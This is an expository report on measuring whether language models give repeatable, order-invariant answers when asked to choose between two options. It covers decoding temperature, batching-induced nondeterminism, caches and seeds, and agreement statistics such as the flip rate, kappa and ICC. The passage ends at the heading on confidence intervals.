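# Repeatability and invariance checks for language models asked to choose between the same two options

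## Asking a model to choose between the same two options again

Researchers who want to know what a language model prefers, or which of two texts it rates higher, often give it two options and record which one it picks. They can combine many such choices into a ranking of, for example, films, moral values or answers from competing chatbots. The ranking is unreliable if the individual choices are unsound, and two faults are easy to miss. The model may choose differently when it receives exactly the same request again, or it may choose consistently for a reason unrelated to the options, such as favouring whichever comes first. Researchers can detect both faults with repeated requests and some elementary statistics.

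### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two café names a model prefers. The names below are invented, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) used a similar task. It gave two models eight choices with no right answer, including a café name, a colour pairing and a melody, to see whether a difference between the models on value dilemmas also appeared in matters of taste.

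The tester's script sends the model a short prompt containing the question of which name is better for a café, the options "A. Copper Kettle" and "B. Blue Door", and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The script also sends the model's name and a few settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. The model replies "A". The script's parser then looks up which option was labeled A in this request and records "Copper Kettle".

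A pairwise query is a single request asking a model to choose between two options. Its presentation is its exact wording, option order, labels and settings. For example, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of moral judgements in several languages, uses the same model, language, story, pair of concepts, form of question, term named in the question, answering instructions and option order across repeated prompts. Changing any of these creates a new presentation, even if a human reader would call it the same question. A repeat is a separate request with the same presentation. Asking again in the same conversation does not count, because the earlier answer would be part of the model's input.

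*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents its procedure as an algorithm. For each pair of items, the script draws two random letters as labels, builds the question in several wordings and in both orders, and sends every version a fixed number of times. Three wordings and ten repeats would mean sixty requests per pair. The parser matches each returned letter to its item, credits that item with a win, and discards any reply that matches neither label. Discarding these replies is reasonable, but if the model refuses or hedges mostly when the choice is hard, the remaining replies make it look more decisive than it was.

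Studies also differ in which answers they allow. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) counts a tie as a possible verdict, and one setting in *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" to the two options. A model that picks Copper Kettle when forced to choose might well have taken a tie if it were offered. The measuring procedure therefore includes the parser and the list of permitted answers as well as the model and the questions.

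All of this is black-box testing. The tester sees requests and replies but not the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took the idea from software engineering, where it means testing a system without knowing its internal structure. They point out that the same tests therefore work on a third party's model when its owner gives no access to the internals.

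Some interfaces return slightly more than the letter. They report the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, used this in one of their protocols, where a model had to judge with a single A or B whether a partly shown solution would turn out correct. They switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and computed

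r = e^(ℓ₊) / (e^(ℓ₊) + e^(ℓ₋)),

where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the logarithms of the probabilities of the "correct" and the "incorrect" label. A reading of this kind shows how strongly the model leaned, which the bare letter does not. It is still black-box access, though, and the number itself can shift between identical requests, so the tester has to repeat the request anyway.

### What a single answer is worth

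The process that produced the reply "A" is partly random, so the useful quantity is the choice probability p, the probability that the model picks a particular option, here Copper Kettle, under one presentation. Replies are counted by the option's content, not its letter, so if Copper Kettle moves to second place and the model answers "B", that still counts as choosing Copper Kettle.

Let p be the probability that a model picks Copper Kettle over Blue Door in a single reply. One reply is weak evidence about p. A single Copper Kettle reply favours p = 0.95 over p = 0.55, which is close to a coin toss, by only 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1. Even a model that leans clearly towards Blue Door, with p = 0.3, picks Copper Kettle in three out of ten single trials on average. If the model picks Copper Kettle in k of n repeats, k/n estimates p, and the estimate becomes more precise as n grows.

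The probability p applies to a single presentation of the options, and pooling results from different presentations can hide the effect of position. Suppose a model always picks Copper Kettle when it is listed first and never when it is listed second. If a tester pools equal numbers of requests in both orders, Copper Kettle's share is 0.5. A model that picks at random, with p = 0.5 in either order, also produces a pooled share of about 0.5. The tester can distinguish the two models only by counting the results for each order separately.

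Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions, fifty times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. Both models are small and long since superseded, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, which makes disagreement more likely than it would be between a good answer and a bad one. The script also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the 13.6% combines variation between identical requests with any effect of the order.

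### Repeatable, invariant, valid

A model's choice is repeatable if the model gives the same answer each time it receives the identical request. To check this, the tester sends the café request twenty times, changing nothing, and compares the replies.

An invariance test checks whether an irrelevant change to the prompt alters the model's choice. The tester might list Blue Door first, use X and Y as labels, or replace "Which name do you prefer?" with "Which name do you like more?" The tester has to judge which changes are irrelevant, and that judgment can be wrong. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tastes in film, compares four similar wordings of its question. One is about fit with an audience instead of quality, and the study includes it because it should produce a different ranking. "Which name do you prefer?" and "Which name would customers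 prefer?" are also different questions, so a model can answer them differently without being inconsistent.

A model's choices can be repeatable without being invariant to the order of the options, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model replies "A" to all twenty requests, and again to all twenty after the names trade places. Each set of repeats agrees perfectly, but the model has chosen a different café in each set. A model with p = 0.6 in either order gives answers that vary a good deal between repeats, but the order has no influence on them. Repeatability without invariance also occurs in practice. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer and Kumar, 2026) reports strong and reproducible preferences that can nonetheless change radically with seemingly unimportant variations in the question.

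The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use, so validity is a property of the interpretation rather than of the test itself. Suppose Copper Kettle wins all twenty repeats, in both orders and under every wording. The claim that the model picks Copper Kettle when asked this question is then well supported. The claim that the model prefers Copper Kettle is stronger and needs more evidence, because the model might be reproducing which words appear near "café" in its training text, or predicting what a typical user wants to hear. Both of these explanations predict the same twenty answers as a preference would, so repeating the question again won't distinguish between them.

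Studies of preferences do not always distinguish between whether a model's choices are repeatable and whether they reflect its preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* treats its repeat test, in which each model sees the same pair ten times at temperature 0, as a check on whether the preferences are valid. *Mind the Gap* argues that its rankings of values are stable across identical runs because the settings minimise randomness, and that they therefore reflect "genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". The claim about noise is fair, but a fixed habit of answering "A" would be just as stable, and reducing randomness would not remove it. Both studies also vary their wording, which is a separate and necessary check.

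Repeats are still a good place to begin. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, studied chatbots' written answers about bird flu and argue that consistency has to come before accuracy. If the answers vary from one run to the next, an expert's grade for one answer may not reflect the chatbot's overall accuracy.

### Where these ideas come from

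Metrology, the science of measurement, has the strictest vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM defines *measurement repeatability* as precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the same operators measure the same or similar objects again within a short time, using the same procedure and measuring system in the same place and under the same operating conditions. Reproducibility is precision when the places, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM says a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

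Someone testing a language model can meet most of the repeatability conditions but cannot confirm that they are using "the same measuring system". That would require the same model on the same machinery, and many users' requests share a commercial provider's servers. Zhu and Zhang write that on such an endpoint "a model name is not a frozen instrument". The working definition of repeatability for language models is therefore weaker. It is the closeness of results when the tester holds fixed everything they control.

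Writers on language models have used the word "reproducibility" more broadly than usual. Dalla Pria and colleagues use it for agreement between answers to the same question reframed in five ways, each prompting a different style of reasoning. In this report, that comparison counts as an invariance test, provided the reframing is irrelevant to the answer.

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. To measure test-retest reliability, as NCME defines it, they give the same test to the same group twice, some time apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. Strictly parallel forms are different versions of a test that measure the same thing and have the same average scores and spread in the population of interest. The café query with its options swapped is an attempt at a parallel form, and an invariance test checks whether it worked. Psychologists also distinguish random error from systematic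 error, which shifts scores consistently in one direction for reasons unrelated to what the test measures. A bias towards the first option is systematic, so twenty repeats in the same order will average out the random error but not the bias.

People are hard to retest because they remember their earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants return after three days to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses, with their earlier choices hidden. NCME notes that testers generally can't collect repeated scores from one person under identical conditions, so they estimate the error from group data instead. Testers can come much closer to collecting such scores from a language model, because a fresh request carries no memory of the last one and a script can send two hundred requests in an afternoon.

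Invariance tests come from software testing, where they were used to check programs whose correct output nobody knows. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking such a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. In a large network the answer is hard to confirm, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a program that returns two different numbers contains an error. Another example is a program that solves a system of linear equations, where listing the same equations in a different order must not change the solution. A survey of the method by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues uses the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x), which can expose a faulty sine function even when the tester doesn't know the sine of x.

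Ribeiro and colleagues brought the approach to language software in a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. For programs that decide whether two questions are duplicates, one version of the test requires the same verdict for (a, b) as for (b, a). This is nearly the same as swapping the names in the café query. A preference, like the route through a large network, has no answer key to check it against.

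Chen and colleagues treat a single mismatch as proof of an error because they expect the program to give the same output whenever the input is the same. A model that answers with some randomness, however, will sometimes produce a mismatch even when the request has not changed. A tester has to know how often that happens before attributing a mismatch to the order of the options.

### Judges and preferences

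Pairwise queries serve two purposes. In one, the model acts as a judge and picks the better of two texts, typically answers from two chatbots to the same question. According to Yagubyan, developers use the verdicts to rank models on public leaderboards and to train reward models, which learn from comparisons to score text and then steer the training of a chatbot. Zhu and Zhang add that judges also decide which texts enter a training set. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts can reorder a leaderboard even though no chatbot on it has changed. A judge that favours the first answer gives an advantage to whichever chatbot the script lists first, and if its verdicts are used in training, the chatbot learns from the error.

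The other kind of measurement concerns the model's own choices, whether between films, café names or the two sides of a moral dilemma. These measurements matter both for scientific claims about what a model favours and for the advice people receive. Blumer and Kumar give "What should I name my child?" as an example of a question users ask. They raise the prospect of manipulation because, if the favoured name depends on how the request is phrased, whoever controls the phrasing can influence the name.

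The same statistics apply to both uses, since the data in each case are counts of one option against another. A judge's verdicts can also be compared with those of human readers, who provide an outside standard even though they disagree among themselves. There is no independent record of which café name a model prefers, so a researcher who reports such a preference depends far more on repeats and invariance tests, and has less other evidence if they fail.

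## Why identical requests return different answers

A language model produces a numerical score for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software, the decoder, uses those scores to choose one token to print, such as "A". Two identical café queries can return different letters because the decoder chooses tokens partly at random even when the scores are the same, or because the scores differ slightly between requests. Lowering the temperature makes the choice less random but does not remove differences in the scores.

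### From scores to a printed letter

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model reads the prompt and gives each token a score, or logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It divides each score z by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and divides by the total for the whole vocabulary:

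pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a pseudo-random number in that range and outputs the token whose interval contains it. If "A" has the interval from 0 to 0.62 and "B" has the rest, a draw of 0.37 outputs "A" and a draw of 0.81 outputs "B".

When a prompt asks for a single letter, nearly all the probability usually falls on "A" and "B", and the tester can ignore the other tokens. Let d be the score of "A" minus the score of "B". The softmax formula then reduces to

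p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

Suppose Copper Kettle is option A and the model's score for it is higher than its score for option B by d = 0.5. With these scores fixed, the probability of choosing Copper Kettle is 0.62 at temperature T = 1, 0.73 at T = 0.5 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. Two testers could therefore measure the same slight preference and report it as 62% at T = 1 and 99% at T = 0.1. With a gap of only 0.04, the model is close to a coin toss at T = 1 (p = 0.51) but picks Copper Kettle 98% of the time at T = 0.01. A choice probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

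Other decoder settings can make a model look more decisive. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. If the threshold is 0.9 and "A" has a probability of 0.92, the decoder keeps only "A" and never prints "B". Setting top-p to 1 avoids this.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured the effect of temperature on one-letter answers. They asked open models four-option general knowledge questions ten times each at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and counted the questions on which at least nine of the ten answers matched. As the temperature rose, that share fell from 79% to 62% to 50% for Llama-3-8B-instruct, but only from 98% to 94% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The formula predicts this pattern if the larger model's scores are further apart. However,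 these questions have right answers, and a large model's scores for two café names may not be so far apart.

### When the model reasons before answering

The formula applies when a model prints its letter immediately after the prompt. Many current models first write a passage of reasoning, sampling each token, and the letter then depends on the sampled reasoning.

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning passages end by favouring Copper Kettle and 40% by favouring Blue Door, and that the model then prints the matching letter with probability 0.99. Over many repeats it picks Copper Kettle about 60% of the time. Yet in each run the score gap at the final letter is about 4.6 towards whichever option the reasoning favoured, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. The gap measures only how firmly the letter follows from that particular passage of reasoning, so it can't be used to estimate how often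 the model's reasoning favours each option.

The formula also can't predict what a lower temperature will do. Temperature alters the odds at each of perhaps hundreds of tokens, and the passage built from the most likely token at every step might lead to Blue Door even if most sampled passages lead to Copper Kettle. When a model reasons first, the tester has to estimate p by repeating the whole request. The tester may also be unable to choose the temperature. Zhu and Zhang found one provider that rejected zero and accepted only 0.6.

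### Why temperature zero is not enough

Putting T = 0 into the softmax formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and picks the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so if the scores were identical every time, the letter would be too.

On a shared server, the scores differ slightly between identical requests because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a vast number of such additions to compute its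 scores.

Other people's requests can change the order in which a model's numbers are added. A provider's server processes several requests together, in a batch, to use its graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, may split up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the options' scores. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work by engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, stress that the GPU need not be doing anything random, because the same batch can give the same result every time. But the tester does not control who else is using the server. A small change in the scores can switch the answer from "A" to "B" if the two are nearly tied, but not if "A" is comfortably ahead.

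Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran each sequence of text through a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice on its own and once in a batch of 32, and compared the most likely next token at 32,640 positions. The two solo runs matched exactly. Batching changed the most likely token at 62 positions, and at all of them the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

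How often batching changes a token depends heavily on the number format. Those 62 changes occurred in float16, a 16-bit format. Bfloat16, which is common in deployed models, keeps fewer significant digits, and in a separate comparison its disturbances were eight times as large. Batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the 32-bit format. Even in bfloat16, 99.9% of the disturbances moved the gap between the top two scores by no more than 0.375. By the formula above, a gap of 0.375 corresponds to p = 0.59 at T = 1. If larger models behave similarly, then when batching changes a one-letter answer at temperature zero, the model was close to indifferent between the two options. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the model tested has only half a billion parameters.

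Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities instead of the printed tokens. They ran open models, most with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on a single GPU in bfloat16, repeating each test 50 times in batches with other questions. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely varied between runs. Those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, although the abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.

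The scores shifted by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax function, which is steepest when the two options are equally likely. At T = 1, widening the score gap by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991.

For a single letter sampled at T = 1, a shift of two or three hundredths in probability hardly matters, because with p = 0.6 and twenty repeats the observed share has a standard error of about 0.11. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so any remaining variation comes from differences in the scores between runs.

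It is less clear how large the effect is under a given load. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, up to the largest size they tried, 16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference in the typical disturbance between batches of 2 and 64. They also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. In one bfloat16 test, batching disturbed about 54% of the score gaps when the text was 256 tokens long and none when it was 512. A tester could therefore see perfect agreement with one prompt, then lose it after adding a sentence.

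### Replaying the same hundred requests

Zhu and Zhang measured the variation on commercial services. They asked a judge model to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, with the temperature at zero, a fixed seed and reasoning switched off. They saved 100 such requests and sent them again, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. The judge returned the same ranking for 78 of them.

They first called this "overnight drift" because they assumed something at the provider had changed between the two days. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, at least two hours apart, and compared every pair of rounds. The median agreement was 0.805 between rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days, so the overnight wait added no measurable disagreement. A second experiment over five more days in August 2026 gave 0.815 and 0.810.

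In the second experiment, the median agreement within a day still ranged from 0.780 to 0.825 across days. Nothing Zhu and Zhang recorded would have predicted the worst day, so a tester can't choose a steadier day in advance.

These rates are for complete rankings of ten items, not single pairs. Each ranking contains 45 pairs, and one swap between neighbours makes the whole ranking count as different. An agreement of 0.80 therefore does not mean that the answer to a café query would change in a fifth of repeats. The same replays agreed far more often when Zhu and Zhang scored them pair by pair. They also say their task family created its own worst case by producing so many near-ties.

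Zhu and Zhang then sent the same 100 requests to models from four providers, again five times a day on two days. The table gives the median agreement between complete rankings. The last column describes the system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it.

| Provider | Model | Same-day agreement | Same-day minus cross-day | System fingerprint |
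|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | deepseek-v4-flash | 0.879 | 0.000 | One constant value |
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | 0.850 | 0.000 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen | qwen3.7-plus | 0.775 | −0.005 | None |
| Mistral | mistral-small-2603 | 0.740 | 0.000 | None |

All four models varied about as much within a day as between days. The figures don't show which model judges best, since a model can repeat the same wrong ranking indefinitely.

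The fingerprint did not predict which replies would agree, although it should help a tester separate changes at the provider from ordinary variation. OpenAI's replies matched slightly less often when they shared a fingerprint (0.854) than when their fingerprints differed (0.884). DeepSeek returned the same detailed fingerprint throughout, including the build, number format and a date, yet about 12% of the rankings differed between rounds. The fingerprint is still worth logging, because a change in it may help explain a later shift in results.

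To test whether controlling the server would solve the problem, Zhu and Zhang ran the same requests on an open model they hosted themselves. They used batch-invariant kernels, which are meant to do the arithmetic in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With no other traffic, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched between passes, compared with 89.3% when eight streams of other requests ran at the same time. Counting malformed rankings as disagreements lowers these figures to 92.8% and 83.0%.

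On this one machine and model, heavy traffic was enough to lower agreement to about the level of the commercial services, even with kernels that should have prevented the drop. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that traffic causes the variation at the four providers, because outsiders cannot see how those providers batch requests. It is safer for testers to measure repeatability on the service and at the settings their study will use, regardless of the provider's documentation.

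### Repeats that are copies of one answer

Some testing setups return the same answer to repeated requests even when fresh draws from the model would differ, so twenty matching replies carry no more information than one.

A cache can make a model look more repeatable than it is. It stores the reply to a request and returns the same text when the identical request arrives again, without running the model. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because these may include undisclosed caches. The tester's own software may also keep one to save money. The key-value cache inside a model does not have this effect, because it stores intermediate calculations for earlier tokens and the model still generates each new token.

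A tester can switch off every cache in the script and in any service between the script and the provider. To check for a cache on the provider's side, the tester can add a meaningless serial number to each prompt so that no two requests are identical. This creates new presentations, so it belongs in a side experiment. If agreement drops sharply when the numbers are added, a cache is a likely explanation, although the numbers might also have affected the answers.

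A tester can also check one-letter answers against the reported token probabilities. If the interface gives "A" a probability of 0.7 at the temperature in use, the chance of twenty "A" replies in a row is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A tester who sees twenty anyway has reason to suspect a cache, a fixed seed or a decoder setting such as top-p. Running an open model on one's own machine rules out a provider's cache.

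A fixed seed has much the same effect as a cache. The seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. If "A" covers the interval from 0 to 0.62 and the seed produces a draw of 0.37, the decoder prints "A" on every repeat, as long as the scores stay the same. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, an early small model, should generate identical text at a temperature of 0.8 because they share a seed.

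The seed is therefore the one setting that should not stay fixed across repeats. The tester can leave it out, or give each repeat a different seed and record it, which keeps the draws separate and still lets someone rerun the experiment. The tester should also check how the service handles the seed. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, Mistral's service rejected the field, and in four cases a provider's documentation contradicted how a request field actually behaved. Under greedy decoding the seed should have no effect, so it does not explain the agreement in their replays.

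An earlier answer left in the conversation is a subtler problem. The model generates a new reply each time, but it may try to stay consistent with its first "A". There is little evidence on how much this matters. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, fed each answer back into the next prompt at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers, as a share of all runs, fell from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 0.093 to 0.100 for a small Llama model. The answers were free text, so the effect on a choice between two letters could be quite different.

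To prevent this, the script should build each request from scratch, and the tester should save the full text of every request and confirm that repeats are identical. Zhu and Zhang did this by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the full request, and all 100 matched in their next-day replay. A checksum covers only what the script sends, so if the service stores conversations or user memories, the tester also has to turn that feature off or start a new session for every repeat.

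## How agreement between repeated answers is measured

Suppose a tester sends the café query ten times, changing nothing, and the model picks Copper Kettle eight times and Blue Door twice. Researchers can summarize these counts with several measures, which are not interchangeable. For example, these ten replies give a flip rate of 0.20 and a repeat agreement of 0.644.

### Statistics for a single query

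The flip rate is the share of repeats that differ from the most common answer. Yagubyan computes it as

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N,

where N is the number of trials and the other symbols are the counts of each verdict. Here it is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. With few repeats the flip rate tends to come out too low, because the tester decides which answer is the most common only after seeing the replies. A model that chooses between two options at random has an average flip rate of 0.25 over three repeats, 0.38 over ten and 0.44 over fifty. This makes it hard to compare flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats. The name also varies in meaning. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use "position flip rate" for the share of items on which a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places, which is the result of an invariance test.

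Repeat agreement is the chance that two repeats give the same choice. Ten replies can be matched up in 45 ways. In 28 of these both replies are Copper Kettle, and in one both are Blue Door, so the agreement is 29/45 = 0.644. If a replies pick one option and b pick the other, the general formula is

[a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

When p is estimated from the replies, calculating repeat agreement as p² + (1 − p)² gives a result that is too high on average. An estimate of 0.8 from ten replies gives 0.68, which would be correct if p were exactly 0.8. The bias arises because the formula compares each reply with all ten, including itself, and a reply always matches itself. The error is worst in small samples. For a model that chooses at random, the true repeat agreement is 0.5, but the formula averages 0.75 with only two repeats.

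Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 bits when every reply is the same, 1 bit for an even split between two options, and 0.72 bits for an eight-to-two split. With only two possible answers, it ranks queries in the same order as the flip rate, so it adds little. It is more useful when the model can also answer "tie". If eight replies are "Copper Kettle" and two are "Blue Door", changing one "Blue Door" to "tie" leaves the flip rate at 0.20 but raises the entropy from 0.72 to 0.92 bits.

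Complete agreement means that every repeat gave the same choice. Its probability over n repeats is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls as n grows. With p = 0.9 it is 0.82 for two repeats, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. The model is equally consistent in all three cases, so a rate of complete agreement means nothing without the number of repeats. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports "exact consistency", the percentage of texts to which a judge gives an identical score three times. A study that asked ten times would find a lower percentage with the same judge.

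A three-run figure can be converted into an upper limit on repeat agreement. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), the open model Qwen3-32B judged pairs of chatbot conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time in 61.3% of cases. When only two verdicts match, one of the three possible comparisons between runs agrees, so repeat agreement was at most 0.613 + 0.387/3 = 0.74. It could have been lower, because the judge could also declare a tie and so give three different verdicts.

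### Correcting for chance

A model that picks at random still agrees with itself half the time. Chance-corrected statistics rescale agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The best known is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement between two sets of answers and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate p_e for two runs, the tester calls one option in each pair X and the other Y, multiplies the share of X answers in the first run by the share in the second, does the same for Y, and adds the results.

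Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two runs. p_o is the repeat agreement averaged over all questions, and p_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of X and Y. If every question in a study split eight to two, with X ahead in half of them and Y ahead in the other half, then p_o would be 0.644, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.29. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the related Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing replies and can give less weight to disagreements between nearby ratings. Alpha for the Qwen3 verdicts was 0.563.

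Kappa can be negative even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the answers fall on one side. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that when a label appears 95% of the time, two raters would agree by chance in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so an observed agreement of 90% counts as worse than chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of legal summaries, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares model judges with human annotators, attributes its negative kappas largely to the rarity of some violations.

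For pairs of options, kappa can also depend on which option the tester labels X, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs twice. The model picks the stronger option both times in 90 pairs, and picks each option once in the other ten. The table compares kappa when the dataset always stores the stronger option as X with kappa when the tester chooses X by tossing a coin.

| | Stronger option always X | X decided by coin toss |
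|---|---|---|
| Model picks X in both runs | 90 | 45 |
| Model picks Y in both runs | 0 | 45 |
| Runs differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The model's answers are identical in both columns, but changing how the tester records them moves kappa from worse than chance to near 0.8. A kappa above 0.8 is usually read as strong agreement, a convention *AdversaBench* (2026) repeats.

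Norman and colleagues found this problem in RewardBench, a standard test set for judges that stores the correct answer first in every pair. If every correct label is "A", p_e equals p_o and kappa is zero however good the judge is. They predicted kappa values no higher than 0.05. After their script randomised the positions, the judges scored between 0.616 and 0.898.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's case for chance correction is sound when the labels have a fixed meaning. In one of their tests, a judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. A judge that answered "consistent" 95% of the time without reading anything would agree with itself about 90% of the time. In the café query, by contrast, X is only the tester's name for one of the options. The model never sees that name, so it can't favour X unless the script also shows X first.

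For choices between two options, raw repeat agreement is the better figure to report, with a reminder that random choice gives 0.5. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are deliberately lopsided. It instead reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa known as PABAK. With two options, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which is reasonable if the tester also explains how the options were coded.

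### When the replies are scores

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is suitable when each reply is a number, such as a mark out of ten. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items rather than between repeated scores of the same item. Yagubyan's two judges also scored each answer individually, from 1 to 10, fifty times. The ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini.

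These values are low partly because the answers' scores were so similar. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, but the answers averaged 9.3 or 9.4, so there was little difference between them. If the answers' underlying scores had a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have produced an ICC of 0.92. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.977 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over three runs at temperature zero, with 94% of scores identical. A reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the judges without knowing how varied the items were in each study.

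A tester could code choices as 0 and 1 and compute an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The result would be close to Fleiss' kappa and would depend on the coding in the same way.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable replies

Suppose the ten requests instead return six Copper Kettles, two Blue Doors and two refusals. If the tester drops the refusals, the flip rate is 0.25 and the repeat agreement is 0.57. Counting refusals as a third answer changes these to 0.40 and 0.38. The first calculation measures how consistent the model is when it does choose, while the second measures how predictable its reply is, including whether it refuses. If the tester publishes the count of every kind of reply, readers can do either calculation.

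If the prompt allows a tie, a tie is a valid answer and belongs in the denominator. A refusal is also model behavior and should have its own category. An unreadable reply is a failure of the measurement setup, even if the parser caused it. Zhu and Zhang decided before collecting their data to keep every planned replay in the denominator, so they could not improve the result by discarding awkward cases.

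Other studies keep only complete or valid data. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five model judges classify 6,675 prompts, and computed Fleiss' kappa on the 6,552 for which all five gave a valid label. This excluded fewer than 2% of the prompts, so leaving out hard cases could have raised the raw agreement only slightly. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, collected replies from open models until he had forty valid ones for each version of a prompt. To limit the effect of discarding invalid replies, he kept a temperature setting only if at least 95% of the replies in an initial batch were valid.

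A scoring rule can also create ties that no model reported. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), judges could not answer "tie", but the scoring rule recorded one if a judge's preference reversed when the two answers swapped places. Someone who reused those scores could easily mistake sensitivity to order for a judgement that the answers were equally good.

Two statistics in the same study can be hard to compare if they treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues found that judges' raw agreement with human labels exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons in which human readers could declare a tie. They attribute the gap to a chance agreement of about one third. But with chance agreement at one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, and they report 0.511. Their raw figure leaves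 out comparisons that humans labelled as ties. If their kappa includes those comparisons, as seems likely, much of the gap arises because the two statistics cover different sets of comparisons.

### Confidence intervals

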